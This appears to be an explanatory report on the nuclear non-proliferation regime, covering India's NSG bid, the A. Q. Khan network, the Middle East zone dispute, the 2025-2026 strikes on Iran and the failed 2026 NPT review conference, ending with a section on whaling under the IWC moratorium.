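India applied for full NSG membership in 2016. The group discussed non-NPT states in Seoul that June and decided only to keep talking, as World Nuclear News' *No decision on India's NSG membership* (2016) reported. The application has not advanced since. India was still collecting endorsements in June 2026, when Slovakia restated its support, according to India Gazette's *Slovakia reaffirms constructive approach for India Nuclear Suppliers Group membership*.

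India already has most of the trade, so membership would mainly bring status and a vote. CAPSS (2026), an Indian defence research centre, lists "strategic legitimacy" among India's aims, along with access to advanced technology. The vote would matter because the group works by consensus, so India could block Pakistan's entry.

China is the main obstacle to India's admission to the Nuclear Suppliers Group. It wants India to sign the NPT first, according to *Nuclear Suppliers Group*, a coverage page on the Indian news site ThePrint, and American officials have blamed China's veto for the deadlock. *Balancing non-proliferation and commercial interest*, a commentary in the Pakistani newspaper The News International, also named Switzerland and Austria among the governments that were reluctant in 2016, and judged that the United States had less leverage than in 2008. China does not belong to the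 missile and conventional-arms groups that have admitted India.

### India's nuclear trade in 2025 and 2026

The waiver opened the market, but India's nuclear industry has grown slowly. The separation plan listed 15 reactors with about 3 gigawatts of capacity in 2006. By December 2025 India had 24 reactors with just under 8 gigawatts, according to World Nuclear News' *India's nuclear-focused SHANTI Bill completes legislative process* (2025). No American company has built a reactor there since the deal. One reason is a 2010 Indian liability law that gave plant operators wide scope to claim against their equipment suppliers after an accident.

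India repealed that law in December 2025. The new SHANTI Act (Sustainable Harnessing and Advancement of Nuclear Energy for Transforming India) lets private companies run nuclear plants and enrich uranium up to a limit the government sets. The government wants 100 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2047. In July 2026 it told Parliament that it had not yet licensed any private company, as webindia123's *Govt informs Parliament no private nuclear licences granted as SHANTI Act rules* (2026) reported. It released draft rules for public consultation the following month.

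In July 2026 India completed a uranium deal with Australia, which has the world's largest known reserves and had once refused to sell to India because India was outside the NPT. *Can Australian uranium fuel India's nuclear future without sparking arms race?* (Mukherji, 2026) attributes the years of delay to concerns about safeguards. The waiver had permitted such sales since 2008 but did not require them, so suppliers could keep stricter rules of their own.

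### General criteria or an exception for one country?

The United States negotiated the deal with India alone, although analysts had often treated the three holdouts as a single problem. Perkovich wrote in 2004 that many experts and governments were looking for ways to involve India, Pakistan and Israel together in strengthening non-proliferation rules.

The Hyde Act allowed a waiver of the law for India alone. It also lists general conditions for nuclear trade with a country that never joined the NPT, but only as a statement of Congress's opinion. The country should have a responsible record on weapons technology, a "functioning and uninterrupted democratic system of government" and a foreign policy in line with that of the United States. Pakistan, where the army had seized power in 1999, could not have met the democracy condition.

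The NSG could instead publish one set of entry terms for all holdouts. Tasleem describes proposals to make membership depend on steps such as separating civilian from military facilities, accepting an Additional Protocol and signing the test-ban treaty. A holdout would then know what it had to do to join, and its ties to the United States or China would matter less. Admitting Pakistan on these terms would also bring its nuclear trade with China under the group's rules.

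Each holdout has a reason to refuse, though. India already has the trade, so it has little need to sign the test-ban treaty to gain membership. Pakistan will not concede more than India does. Israel has signed but not ratified the test-ban treaty, and it already follows the NSG's guidelines. But it could hardly declare which of its facilities are military without ending its silence about the bomb. Tasleem concludes that the 2008 waiver drastically reduced the value of membership as a bargaining tool. The suppliers would have had more to bargain with if they had agreed on criteria before the waiver, when they could still offer access to the trade itself.

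## Why did most other states still give up nuclear weapons?

Most states had no strong reason to want nuclear weapons, and many of those that did want them relied on an ally's protection or feared losing its support. The NPT reinforced these motives by giving governments some assurance that their rivals were abstaining too. It is harder to tell how much of the restraint the treaty itself caused, because states chose whether to join.

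In March 1963, when four countries had the bomb, President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 might have it in the 1970s. Nine countries have it today. Robichaud's Asterisk essay traces the warning to a secret Pentagon study, which named eight countries that might acquire the bomb by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, West Germany and Israel. Four of the eight eventually built the bomb, and South Africa later gave its weapons up.

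The forecasters went wrong partly because they assumed that any country able to build a bomb would do so. Dozens of countries now have the money, scientists and technology to build one, according to *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, an essay from CSIS, a Washington research institute. Lack of means may explain why many small, poor states have no bomb, but it can't explain why Germany, Japan and Sweden have none. Because the forecasters misjudged what governments wanted, the gap between the 25 nuclear states they predicted and the nine that exist does not measure what the treaty achieved.

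### The late joiners

Five states that had at first refused the treaty joined it in the 1990s, after the threats they faced had faded or because they gave up little by joining.

South Africa built its bombs while its army was fighting in Angola against Cuban troops and forces with Soviet arms. By 1989 the Cubans were leaving, and a new president, F. W. de Klerk, wanted to end apartheid and the country's isolation. His government dismantled the weapons and joined the treaty in 1991, but did not admit to having had them until 1993. Some observers suspect that his government also did not want to leave the weapons to a black-majority government. Verdier (2008), in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, gives American diplomacy part of the credit. Zambia and Tanzania, which had also stayed out for two decades, joined in 1991 too, as did Zimbabwe, which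 had been independent since 1980.

France and China joined the treaty in 1992 and kept their arsenals. France had said in 1968 that it would behave as if it were a party. In 1991, after the Gulf War had exposed a secret weapons programme in Iraq, it announced that it would join. China had long denounced the treaty as a device of the superpowers. Once France had decided to join, China risked being the only nuclear-weapon state outside the treaty while it was trying to repair its reputation after the Tiananmen Square killings. Two months after France's announcement, China said that it would join too.

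Argentina and Brazil had run rival nuclear programmes under military governments and, like India, called the NPT discriminatory. Civilians took power in Argentina in 1983 and in Brazil in 1985. The two governments opened nuclear sites to each other and in 1991 set up a joint inspection agency. Argentina joined the NPT in 1995 and Brazil in 1998, after they had settled the rivalry that made a bomb attractive.

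### How the treaty became permanent

The NPT's initial term ran out in 1995, which gave the non-nuclear-weapon states some leverage. If they renewed the treaty only for a fixed period, they could demand progress on disarmament before renewing it again. The nuclear-weapon states wanted it extended indefinitely and got this without a vote. Hanson writes that some non-nuclear-weapon states agreed under pressure and have since regretted it.

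The nuclear-weapon states made several concessions in return. They repeated their promise to disarm and accepted a stronger system of reviews. The conference also called for a treaty banning all nuclear tests, and negotiators finished one in 1996, as the Nautilus Institute's *Nonproliferation and Arms Control* records. It adopted another resolution supporting a Middle East free of nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction, reflecting the region's concern about Israel's arsenal. In April 1995, just before the conference, the UN Security Council had promised support to non-nuclear parties threatened with nuclear attack.

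The conference's president warned that a permanent treaty should not mean permanent "nuclear apartheid". Even so, more than 170 states committed themselves indefinitely while India, Pakistan and Israel remained outside the treaty. Israel's absence affected what other states sought in return for the extension but did not prevent it.

### Did the treaty cause the restraint?

Sceptics argue that the NPT is a result of restraint rather than a cause. On this view, states joined because they did not intend to build a bomb, and a state that changed its mind could ignore the treaty. Defenders reply that inspections make cheating more likely to be detected. They add that membership gives some domestic groups, such as nuclear power plant operators, a reason to oppose a weapons programme that would disrupt their business.

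Comparing parties with non-parties does not settle whether the treaty led states to give up nuclear weapons. A party may never have wanted a bomb, may have wanted one and yielded to pressure, or may have joined under one government and regretted it under the next. All three look the same in a data set, and governments that want a bomb have good reason to hide it. Of 13 statistical studies listed in CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, six found less proliferation among parties, and the other seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

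Fuhrmann and Lupu (2016), in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?*, tried to correct for this by using countries' measured characteristics to estimate how likely each was to have ratified the treaty in each year. They then matched parties with non-parties that had similar estimates. In the matched sample, non-parties had a 6.65 percent chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, compared with 1.14 percent for parties. Parties were also less likely to acquire the weapons.

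CSIS calls this the most credible statistical answer so far, but not proof of cause. Matching can remove only the differences that researchers can measure, and they cannot measure a leader's private wish for a bomb. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that such hidden differences would have to be quite large to reverse their result. There have also been few nuclear programmes, and their dates are often uncertain, so reclassifying a few cases can change the findings of studies like this one.

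In 1963 Sweden's prime minister, Tage Erlander, told the United States that his country could build a bomb quickly and that its decision would depend on whether West Germany got one. He hoped that an agreement between the great powers would spare Sweden the choice. Sweden was interested enough in nuclear weapons to keep a weapons programme until 1972. To give them up, it needed to know that others would abstain, and the treaty, which West Germany signed in 1969, offered some assurance of that.

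No country has produced a nuclear weapon while under the treaty's safeguards, but Iraq came close. In 1991 it had a complete bomb design and about 36 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium. The IAEA counts 25 kilograms as enough for a weapon. Experts later judged that Iraq might have been less than a year from a test. Inspectors had concentrated on the sites that Iraq declared. The IAEA's board then decided that the agency must also look for undeclared material and facilities, and in 1997 it approved the Additional Protocol to widen inspectors' access.

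### Alliances, suppliers and sanctions

A state protected by an ally's nuclear weapons had less need of its own. Norway, a member of NATO, decided early not to build a bomb, while neutral Sweden kept its programme going. Soviet protection and control had a similar effect in Eastern Europe. But an alliance did not always stop a state from building a bomb, since Britain and France both did so as members of NATO.

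A state that protected another could also threaten to withdraw that protection. When South Korea planned to buy a French plant that could separate plutonium, the United States threatened to stop supplying a reactor under construction there and promised to keep its troops in the country. South Korea dropped the purchase. Verdier describes similar American pressure on Taiwan in 1975 and 1976.

The United States had not always wanted its allies to join the treaty. In February 1969 President Nixon ordered officials not to press other countries to ratify it. Henry Kissinger privately told Japan that Washington preferred that it not ratify, so that China would remain unsure of Japan's intentions. *The smiling Buddha effect* (O'Mahoney, 2020) uses diplomatic records to show that India's nuclear test in May 1974 reversed this policy. Nixon ordered a review within five days of the test. American officials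 then led Italy and Japan to believe that their supplies of nuclear fuel depended on ratification, and Kissinger withdrew his earlier advice to Japan.

Canada, which had supplied the reactor that made India's plutonium, was blunter. Canada told Italy it would get no more uranium, and South Korea it would get no reactor, unless they ratified the treaty. Both ratified in 1975, and Japan followed in 1976. O'Mahoney finds that the Canadian threat was decisive in South Korea's decision, which many scholars had credited to the United States. India's test had also strengthened politicians in Italy and Japan who wanted to keep the option of a bomb, so without this pressure the test might have delayed or prevented ratification.

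Sanctions may have deterred other states from starting programmes at all. Nicholas Miller's *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* tests this with global data from 1950 to 2000, a new list of American sanctions, and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan. If Miller is right, the threat of sanctions should have worked best on the states that depended most on the United States.

Consistent with that argument, states that depended on the United States became less likely to pursue a bomb after the sanctions laws of the late 1970s, according to Miller's doctoral thesis, *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation* (2014). Once a programme had begun, sanctions could stop it only if the government depended on the United States and had underestimated the risk of sanctions. Nearly a dozen countries began programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple did in the next three decades, according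 to Brown University's profile of Miller. The thesis attributes most of this decline to the threat of sanctions.

Sanctions alone may not deserve that much credit. The treaty's membership grew from 46 states when it entered into force to 91 by 1975, and exporters were tightening their controls over the same decade. Miller's comparison of dependent and independent states is stronger evidence for the effect of sanctions than the timing is, but many of the dependent states were also allies under American protection, so the same ties that made them vulnerable to sanctions also reduced their need for a bomb.

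### Why two enemies enforced the same treaty

Ireland and other states had called for a treaty since the 1950s (Gibbons 2021), but the superpowers took longer to decide they wanted one. In *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, Coe and Vaynman (2015) combine two common explanations of the NPT, that it was a grand bargain most states accepted willingly and that it was a cartel the nuclear powers imposed on everyone else.

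In Coe and Vaynman's model, most states prefer a world with few nuclear powers and will abstain if they expect others to. A few want the bomb regardless, and if nobody stops them, their rivals will want it too. The superpowers can manage to coerce those few because the rest comply voluntarily. They have to do it together, because if the United States restrained its allies while the Soviet Union let its own build bombs, the Soviet side would gain. Coe and Vaynman argue that both superpowers accepted this burden after France and China had acquired nuclear weapons and become harder to control.

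In *Article Review Forum 68*, Maddux (2017) introduces four scholars' reviews of this and related work. Leopoldo Nuti doubts the explanation of the superpowers' motives. He thinks the Soviet Union worried mainly about West Germany, and that the superpowers cooperated because each could now destroy the other. Julia Macdonald finds the theory convincing but asks whether it can explain enforcement after the Cold War, when one superpower had to bear the burden.

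Events since 1991 also suggest that collusion is only part of the answer. France, China, Argentina and Brazil all joined the treaty after the Cold War ended, and the parties made it permanent in 1995. Nixon's 1969 instruction shows that American enforcement was weak in the treaty's first years. Canada's role in 1975 shows that a country with neither nuclear weapons nor superpower status could help enforce it.

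### One treaty, private bargains and exclusion

If persuading every state is too expensive, the founders of a treaty may do better to leave some out. Verdier sets out this argument in a model in which the nuclear powers offer each state a reward for giving up the bomb. States come in pairs of rivals, and each would gain most by being armed while the other was not. A state accepts the offer if

a ≥ z − c − d

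where *a* is the reward for joining, *z* is the value of having a bomb that the rival lacks, *c* is the cost of building one, and *d* is the penalty for staying out. A bitter rivalry raises the price of a state's consent. An expensive bomb or a heavy penalty lowers it.

A single treaty offers every state the same terms, which is simple but wasteful. Suppose three states would join for rewards of 1, 2 and 3. A treaty that attracts all three must give each of them 3, or 9 in total. Separate deals would require only 6, but each takes time and effort to negotiate. The least wasteful arrangement is therefore a modest treaty for the states that want little, with private deals added for those that want more. The founders exclude any state that demands more than its restraint is worth to them, but they still penalise it, because the prospect of a penalty reduces what other states can demand.

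In Verdier's model, Mexico, Senegal and Morocco joined quickly on the treaty's own terms, South Korea and Taiwan needed guarantees or threats, and India, Pakistan and Israel stayed out because their rivalries were too severe for any offer the superpowers would make. The model also fits Argentina and Brazil, which joined on the standard terms once their rivalry had eased.

In the model, a heavier penalty for staying out persuades more of the reluctant states to join, and these are the members most likely to break the rules secretly. A regime that pushes hard for universal membership therefore needs harsher punishment for cheating.

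The holdouts were penalized less consistently than the model requires. Israel faced almost no penalty, and India had most of its penalty lifted in 2008. In the model, each state also has a single rival, and the nuclear powers act as one player. India had two rivals, and one of them, China, was itself a nuclear power.

### North Korea's withdrawal

North Korea was the kind of reluctant member that Verdier's model predicts will cheat. It joined the treaty in 1985 at the urging of the Soviet Union, which had offered it power reactors. In 1992 inspectors found signs that it had separated more plutonium than it had declared. By then it was losing Soviet protection, which Verdier thinks made it speed up its programme. A deal with the United States froze its plutonium production in 1994.

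In October 2002 the United States accused North Korea of breaking that deal with a secret programme to enrich uranium. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) counts this episode among the major blows to the treaty. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December and announced its withdrawal in January 2003. The treaty requires three months' notice, but North Korea claimed that one day was enough because it had served all but one day of the notice period in 1993 before suspending an earlier withdrawal. The other parties have never settled whether this was valid, and the UN still includes North Korea in its count of 191 parties. North Korea tested its first nuclear bomb in October 2006.

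Unlike India, Pakistan and Israel, North Korea had broken promises it made under the treaty. The Security Council imposed sanctions after its 2006 nuclear test, which it had not done after India and Pakistan tested in 1998. The sanctions did not make North Korea disarm, and its departure showed the other parties that a member could acquire much of what it needed for a bomb, leave the treaty and survive the punishment. Yet no other member has left in more than two decades, not even Japan or South Korea, the two neighbours with most to fear from North Korea's weapons.

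### Did other states imitate the holdouts?

Pakistan is the clearest case of one nuclear programme prompting another. It was responding to India, as India had responded to China, but it had not joined the treaty. After India's 1974 test, the CIA feared that more countries would build a bomb, but only Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea did, and South Africa's reasons were regional. When India and Pakistan tested in 1998, no party to the treaty copied them. At the treaty's review conference two years later, the members rebuked both countries and agreed on new steps towards disarmament, as the Carnegie Endowment recounts.

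Compliance was weaker in the Middle East, where Iraq, Libya and Syria all pursued secret nuclear weapons programmes while they were parties to the treaty. Israel's arsenal was probably one motive, though Iraq was also at war with Iran. None of the three got a bomb, but force was a large part of the reason. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, and UN inspectors dismantled Iraq's later programme after its defeat in 1991. Verdier attributes Egypt's restraint to American diplomacy, which included assurances that Israel would not "introduce" nuclear weapons.

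The three holdouts did not lead many other states to imitate them. Their influence was strongest on their own rivals, and most other states had no comparable reason to respond. But the record cannot show how many would have imitated them without alliances, supplier pressure and military force, because these were present throughout. Much of that pressure depended on the United States and the Soviet Union wanting the same outcome. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation*, published in January 2026, warns that competition among the United States, Russia and China is eroding such cooperation.

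## What harm did the nuclear holdouts do to the treaty?

Pakistan did the most direct damage, because one of its leading nuclear engineers sold the means of making bomb material to Iran, Libya and North Korea, all of which had joined the treaty. Israel's arsenal gave Arab states a lasting grievance, and Israel's attacks on nuclear sites in Iraq, Syria and Iran have strained the inspection system. India has done nothing comparable since its 1974 test. However, parties to the treaty share the blame for much of this harm. They were the customers of the Pakistani engineer's network and many of its suppliers, and the United States joined Israel in bombing Iran.

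### What A. Q. Khan sold

A gas centrifuge is a cylinder that spins fast enough to separate lighter uranium atoms, which can sustain a chain reaction, from heavier ones. Thousands of centrifuges together can make reactor fuel or, with further enrichment, material for a bomb. Abdul Qadeer Khan learned about them while working for a Dutch company in the 1970s and took stolen designs home to Pakistan. Pakistani industry could not make many of the parts, so Khan bought them abroad, mostly in Europe.

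Albright and Hinderstein (2006), in *The A.Q. Khan Illicit Nuclear Trade Network and Implications for Nonproliferation Efforts*, describe how this buying operation slowly turned to selling. Khan wanted profit and resented Western controls on nuclear technology. Pakistan was replacing its first centrifuge model, the P1, with the faster P2, which left him with surplus P1s to sell.

Iran was the network's first major customer and received centrifuge designs and sample machines starting in 1987. In the mid-1990s the network sent it about 500 P1 centrifuges. In a year, these could have made only about a quarter of the weapons-grade uranium needed for one bomb, so the designs were probably more useful to Iran than the machines. The designs let it skip many difficult research steps.

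Libya ordered far more. It bought its first P1s in 1997 and later asked for 10,000 P2s, enough to make uranium for about ten bombs a year. Each P2 has roughly 100 different components, so the network had to arrange for about a million parts. The network also gave Libya a nearly complete set of drawings for a Chinese warhead, which Pakistan appears to have obtained from China in the early 1980s. Neither China nor Pakistan belonged to the treaty then.

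Much less is known about North Korea, which denied having a centrifuge programme. It had already found a way to build a bomb with plutonium, but The Dispatch (2021) credits its later enrichment programme with making more powerful weapons possible. Khan also offered help to Iraq in October 1990. Iraqi officials suspected a trap and asked for a sample, but the Gulf War began three months later and they said they never received one.

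### How the network came to light

American and other intelligence agencies had watched Khan since the late 1970s, and by the late 1990s they had signs of his dealings with Iran and North Korea. Albright and Hinderstein's *Unraveling the A. Q. Khan and Future Proliferation Networks* blames successive Pakistani governments for denying Khan's nuclear trade and blocking investigations, and the United States for too often putting other priorities ahead of stopping him.

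In October 2003 American and British intelligence agencies, working with Germany and Italy, diverted a ship called the BBC China to an Italian port. It was carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. Libya gave up its weapons programme that December and handed over what it had bought, including the warhead drawings. The American secretary of state, Colin Powell, then warned Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, that Washington was about to publish its evidence. Pakistan detained Khan, who confessed in February 2004 and received a conditional pardon.

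Khan said at first that he had acted alone, and later gave several contradictory accounts. According to NTI, an American research group on nuclear threats, he had little or no government oversight, and an aide to Musharraf said Khan had "a complete blank check". Pakistan did not let the IAEA question him in person, so it remains uncertain how much the government knew.

### Why export controls missed it

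The network spread the work so widely that few suppliers could see its purpose. A Malaysian factory made about 15 percent of the components for Libya, apparently without its owners knowing what they were for. Workshops in Turkey assembled motors and power supplies, and a South African company built equipment to feed uranium gas into the centrifuges. Most of the goods went under false papers through Dubai's free-trade zone, where handlers repackaged them for Libya.

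Malaysia was outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group and had weak export laws. South Africa and Turkey belonged to the group but did not properly enforce its rules. Their membership helped the smugglers, because companies there could buy from other member countries almost without checks. Khan's suppliers also chose equipment that fell just short of the specifications on control lists. George Perkovich wrote for the Carnegie Endowment in 2006 that the central players included many prosperous Westerners motivated mainly by greed.

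Pakistan had not joined the NPT, so its nuclear sales did not violate the treaty, and IAEA inspectors had no right to enter its military laboratories. Joining would not necessarily have stopped it from selling in secret, since Iran and Libya were members and broke their commitments. But Albright and Hinderstein thought it unlikely that Iran could have developed centrifuge enrichment without Khan's help. If they are right, a holdout made possible the programme that has since caused the treaty's most serious crisis.

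Governments tightened the rules after Khan's confession. In April 2004 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, which requires every state to control sensitive exports and outlaw the supply of weapons of mass destruction to private groups. Unlike the NPT, it binds India, Pakistan and Israel. The next month the Nuclear Suppliers Group told its members to adopt "catch-all" laws, which let them block exports that are not on any control list but might be meant for a nuclear weapon. The United States also expanded the Proliferation Security Initiative, under which countries cooperate to intercept shipments. Its limits were already apparent, since the agencies that searched the BBC China had missed a consignment of Turkish-made parts, which reached Libya.

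### The dispute over a Middle East zone

In 1974, Iran and Egypt proposed a zone free of nuclear weapons in the Middle East, and in 1990 Egypt extended the proposal to chemical and biological weapons. Arab states took up the proposal at the 1995 conference that made the NPT permanent. They were reluctant to renounce nuclear weapons indefinitely while Israel kept an arsenal outside the treaty. The United States, Britain and Russia therefore sponsored the conference's resolution on the zone, which also called on every state in the region to join the NPT.

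The resolution did not name Israel, but within two years Israel was the only state in the region that had not joined the treaty, and the 2000 review conference named it. Israel has argued that peace and mutual recognition must come before a zone, while Arab governments have wanted disarmament first. The three sponsors had in effect offered Arab states something that only Israel could deliver, but Israel, as a non-party, had not agreed to the resolution and had no duty to carry it out.

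In 2010 the treaty's parties agreed to hold a regional conference in 2012 on a Middle East zone free of weapons of mass destruction. In November 2012 the United States announced that the conference would not take place, and Egypt walked out of an NPT meeting in protest in spring 2013. At the 2015 review conference, Arab states wanted the UN secretary-general to convene the regional conference by March 2016, even if Israel had not agreed to the terms. The United States, Britain and Canada rejected the plan. Review conferences adopt their final documents by consensus, so the 2015 review conference ended without one.

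The dispute began with Israel's refusal to join, but parties to the treaty blocked agreement. The zone's supporters have since moved much of the discussion outside the treaty, to yearly UN conferences that began in 2019 and that Israel and the United States have not attended. No Arab state has left the NPT over the broken promise.

### Israel's strikes on Iraq and Syria

Israel has also used force to keep its neighbours from getting a bomb. In June 1981 its aircraft destroyed Osirak, a reactor that Iraq had bought from France and placed under IAEA safeguards. The Security Council condemned the attack unanimously and called on Israel to put its own nuclear facilities under safeguards, but imposed no sanctions. Iraq then put much more effort into a secret programme to enrich uranium. The raid removed one possible source of bomb material but may also have made Iraq more determined to find another.

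The reactor that Israel destroyed in Syria in 2007 was different because Syria had never declared it to the IAEA. In September 2025 the agency confirmed that samples from a related site contained processed uranium (Liang et al., Arms Control Today, 2025). The strike in Syria therefore exposed both a failure of inspection and a breach by a party to the treaty. Some proposals for enforcing an AI agreement cite strikes like these as a model.

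### The attacks on Iran

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran had breached its safeguards obligations. Israel, which is outside the treaty, began bombing Iran the next day and struck nuclear sites at Natanz, Isfahan and Arak. The United States, one of the treaty's nuclear-weapon states, joined the attacks later that month. Both attacked facilities under safeguards in Iran, a non-nuclear-weapon state under the treaty.

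The strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three of Iran's known working enrichment plants, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026). But Iran has not said what happened to its highly enriched uranium, some of which was close to weapons grade, and has not let inspectors return to the bombed sites. In the quarter before the IAEA's board met in November 2026, the agency's only inspections in Iran were at the undamaged Bushehr power plant.

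Israel and the United States attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, and this war also damaged nuclear facilities. On 18 June, the United States and Iran signed a memorandum on ending the war. They had allowed sixty days to negotiate a final agreement, but that period ended in August without one.

The IAEA knows less about Iran's uranium than it did before the bombing, and each side blames the other for the loss of inspections. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reports that the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, told the Security Council in October that access was Iran's "legal obligation". *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), from the Iranian state outlet Press TV, reports that Iran's envoy, Reza Najafi, replied in November that blaming Iran reversed cause and effect. The attacks did interrupt the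 inspections, but four Western governments told the IAEA's board that month that no technical obstacle prevented inspections from resuming, so Iran's refusal has prolonged the gap.

Iran remains a party to the NPT and has not given notice of withdrawal. In a September 2026 interview reported in Xinhua's *Iran's decision on NPT withdrawal depends on U.S. behavior* (2026), Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, said that the country had not decided whether to withdraw and that much would depend on American behaviour. He also said that Iran still honoured a religious ruling against nuclear weapons by its late supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Rezaei has also said that Iran might leave the treaty if the fighting resumed.

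Pressure within Iran to leave the treaty has grown since then. According to Press TV's *Iran’s NPT exit debate* (2026), calls to reconsider membership now come from the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses the supreme leader. On 23 November the head of the Iranian parliament's national security committee said that members had registered several withdrawal bills and that parliament was ready to act urgently once the country's leaders agreed (RIA Novosti, *Иран подготовил несколько законопроектов о выходе из ДНЯО, заявил депутат*, 2026). If Iran left, it would be the first party to do so since North Korea in 2003.

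Supporters of withdrawal can point out that membership opened Iran's facilities to inspectors but did not protect them from attack, while Israel's arsenal remained outside inspection. Other governments could also conclude that withdrawal is justified, but so far none has used the attacks as grounds to leave.

### Three review conferences without agreement

The dispute over Iran dominated the review conference that met in New York in April and May 2026. It began on the first day, when the United States objected to Iran's nomination as one of 35 vice-presidents, a largely ceremonial post. The conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, circulated four drafts of a final document. According to *Iran At NPT RevCon 2026* (Sethi, 2026), each round of changes weakened the language.

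The final draft said that Iran could "never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". The American delegation insisted on keeping the reference to Iran, according to diplomats quoted in the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). Iran rejected the reference and also objected that the draft had dropped an earlier passage condemning the attacks on its nuclear sites. On 22 May Viet announced that there was no consensus and did not put the document forward.

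| Review conference | What prevented agreement | Who objected | A holdout's part in the dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Plan for a conference on a Middle East zone | United States, Britain and Canada | Israel's arsenal was the main reason for the proposal |
| 2022 | References to Russia's occupation of Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant | Russia | None |
| 2026 | Naming Iran, and omitting condemnation of attacks on its sites | Iran and the United States | Israel had carried out attacks with the United States |

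Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, concludes from these failures that review conferences cannot ignore regional disputes but should not focus on them. Keeping the focus off the Middle East would be hard, because the parties themselves made the zone part of the 1995 settlement. Viet called the paragraph about Iran a very important reason for the 2026 failure, but said that other sections had caused difficulties too.

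A failed conference does not change the treaty's obligations, and the parties again expressed general support for them in New York. Viet nevertheless called the third failure in a row "disastrous for this regime". The harm is mainly political, since the parties lose a chance to agree on what to do next and to put joint pressure on states that break the rules.

### Pakistan's pact with Saudi Arabia

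In September 2025 Pakistan and Saudi Arabia signed a mutual defence agreement. Their joint statement did not mention nuclear weapons, but Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Mohammad Asif, said in a television interview that the country's nuclear capabilities "will be made available" under the pact. In another interview that week he said nuclear weapons were not on the agenda. A Saudi analyst with reported ties to the government called nuclear deterrence "integral" to the agreement and recalled that Saudi Arabia had helped pay for Pakistan's nuclear programme.

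Arms Control Today treated Asif's first remark as a commitment to defend Saudi Arabia with nuclear weapons, the first such promise to another country by a nuclear-armed state outside the treaty. But neither government has published terms specifying when Pakistan would use the weapons or whether it could station them in Saudi Arabia. The contradictory statements may be deliberate, since uncertainty can deter an enemy without committing Pakistan to act.

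A promise of protection would not breach the treaty. The NPT bars Saudi Arabia, as a party, from receiving or controlling nuclear weapons, but it does not bar it from relying on an ally's weapons, as many American allies do. The pact could even reduce Saudi Arabia's reasons to build a bomb. The Saudi government has threatened to get one if Iran does, although it does not yet have the facilities to make bomb material. The pact would do more harm if other states concluded that they could get a nuclear guarantee from a country that accepts none of the treaty's duties.

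### Harm done by the treaty's own members

Some of the treaty's problems have little to do with the holdouts. Non-nuclear-weapon states have complained for decades that the five nuclear-weapon states are not keeping their promise to disarm. The three holdouts have only a small share of the world's warheads, so this complaint would remain even if all three disarmed.

In another article for the Carnegie Endowment, Perkovich argued that this inequality makes other governments less willing to help enforce the treaty. They lose money and political support when they impose export controls and sanctions, and they have less reason to accept those losses when the most powerful members keep their own weapons. The holdouts benefit from this reluctance, although they did not cause it.

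Russia alone blocked the 2022 conference, over its occupation of a nuclear plant in another party's territory. The following year it withdrew its ratification of the 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests, saying it was matching the United States, which has signed the test ban but never ratified it. China has not ratified it either.

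## How did Norway, Iceland and Japan keep whaling under the ban?

Norway hunted under its objection to the moratorium, Iceland under a reservation it made when it rejoined the IWC, and Japan under research permits. Japan had given up its own objection under American pressure, and its permits were harder to defend than Norway's objection or Iceland's reservation.

### Norway's objection

Before the moratorium, Norway killed about 2,000 minke whales a year, according to EIA. Minkes are small for commercially hunted whales and were far more numerous than the larger species that earlier fleets had depleted. Norway's objection to the moratorium left it free to continue, but it paused its commercial hunt in the late 1980s and for some years killed whales only under research permits. It resumed commercial whaling in 1993, with an initial catch of 157 minkes.

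By then Norway had a better scientific argument than in 1982. In 1990, when the promised review of the moratorium was due, the IWC's Scientific Committee concluded that some stocks could sustain limited hunting. As Herzog and Parson recount, the members still refused to lift the moratorium until they had new procedures to ensure whalers kept to their limits. The refusal angered the whaling states, and the committee's chairman resigned. Talks on the procedures then stalled. Norway could say that the IWC was ignoring its own scientists, but opponents could answer that a sustainable quota protects whales only if someone enforces it.

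In April 1992 Norway, Iceland, Greenland and the Faroe Islands founded a separate body to manage marine mammals in the North Atlantic. It might have become a rival to the IWC, but Norway stayed in both. Norway sets its own catch limits for its coastal hunt, and the other IWC members have no vote on them.

### Iceland's return by one vote

Iceland had not formally objected to the moratorium, so it was bound by it. It killed whales under research permits in the late 1980s, left the IWC in 1992 and did no commercial whaling during its ten years outside the commission. In June 2001 it first applied to rejoin with a reservation to the moratorium.

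Members of the International Whaling Commission disagreed about whether it had the power to reject a reservation. The commission's *2001 Annual Meeting* (2001) records that a motion against Iceland's reservation passed by 19 votes to none, with 3 abstentions, after 16 members refused to take part in a vote they considered illegal. The commission then let Iceland attend only as an observer. It upheld that decision in 2002 by 25 votes to 20, and Iceland walked out.

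Iceland tried again that October at a special meeting in Cambridge, England, and this time the members accepted it by 19 votes to 18 (International Whaling Commission press release, 2002). In its reservation, Iceland promised to authorise no commercial whaling before 2006, and none after that while the IWC was making progress on a management scheme for whaling. If the members finished the scheme but did not lift the moratorium within a reasonable time, Iceland would be free to hunt. They never finished it, and Iceland resumed commercial whaling in 2006.

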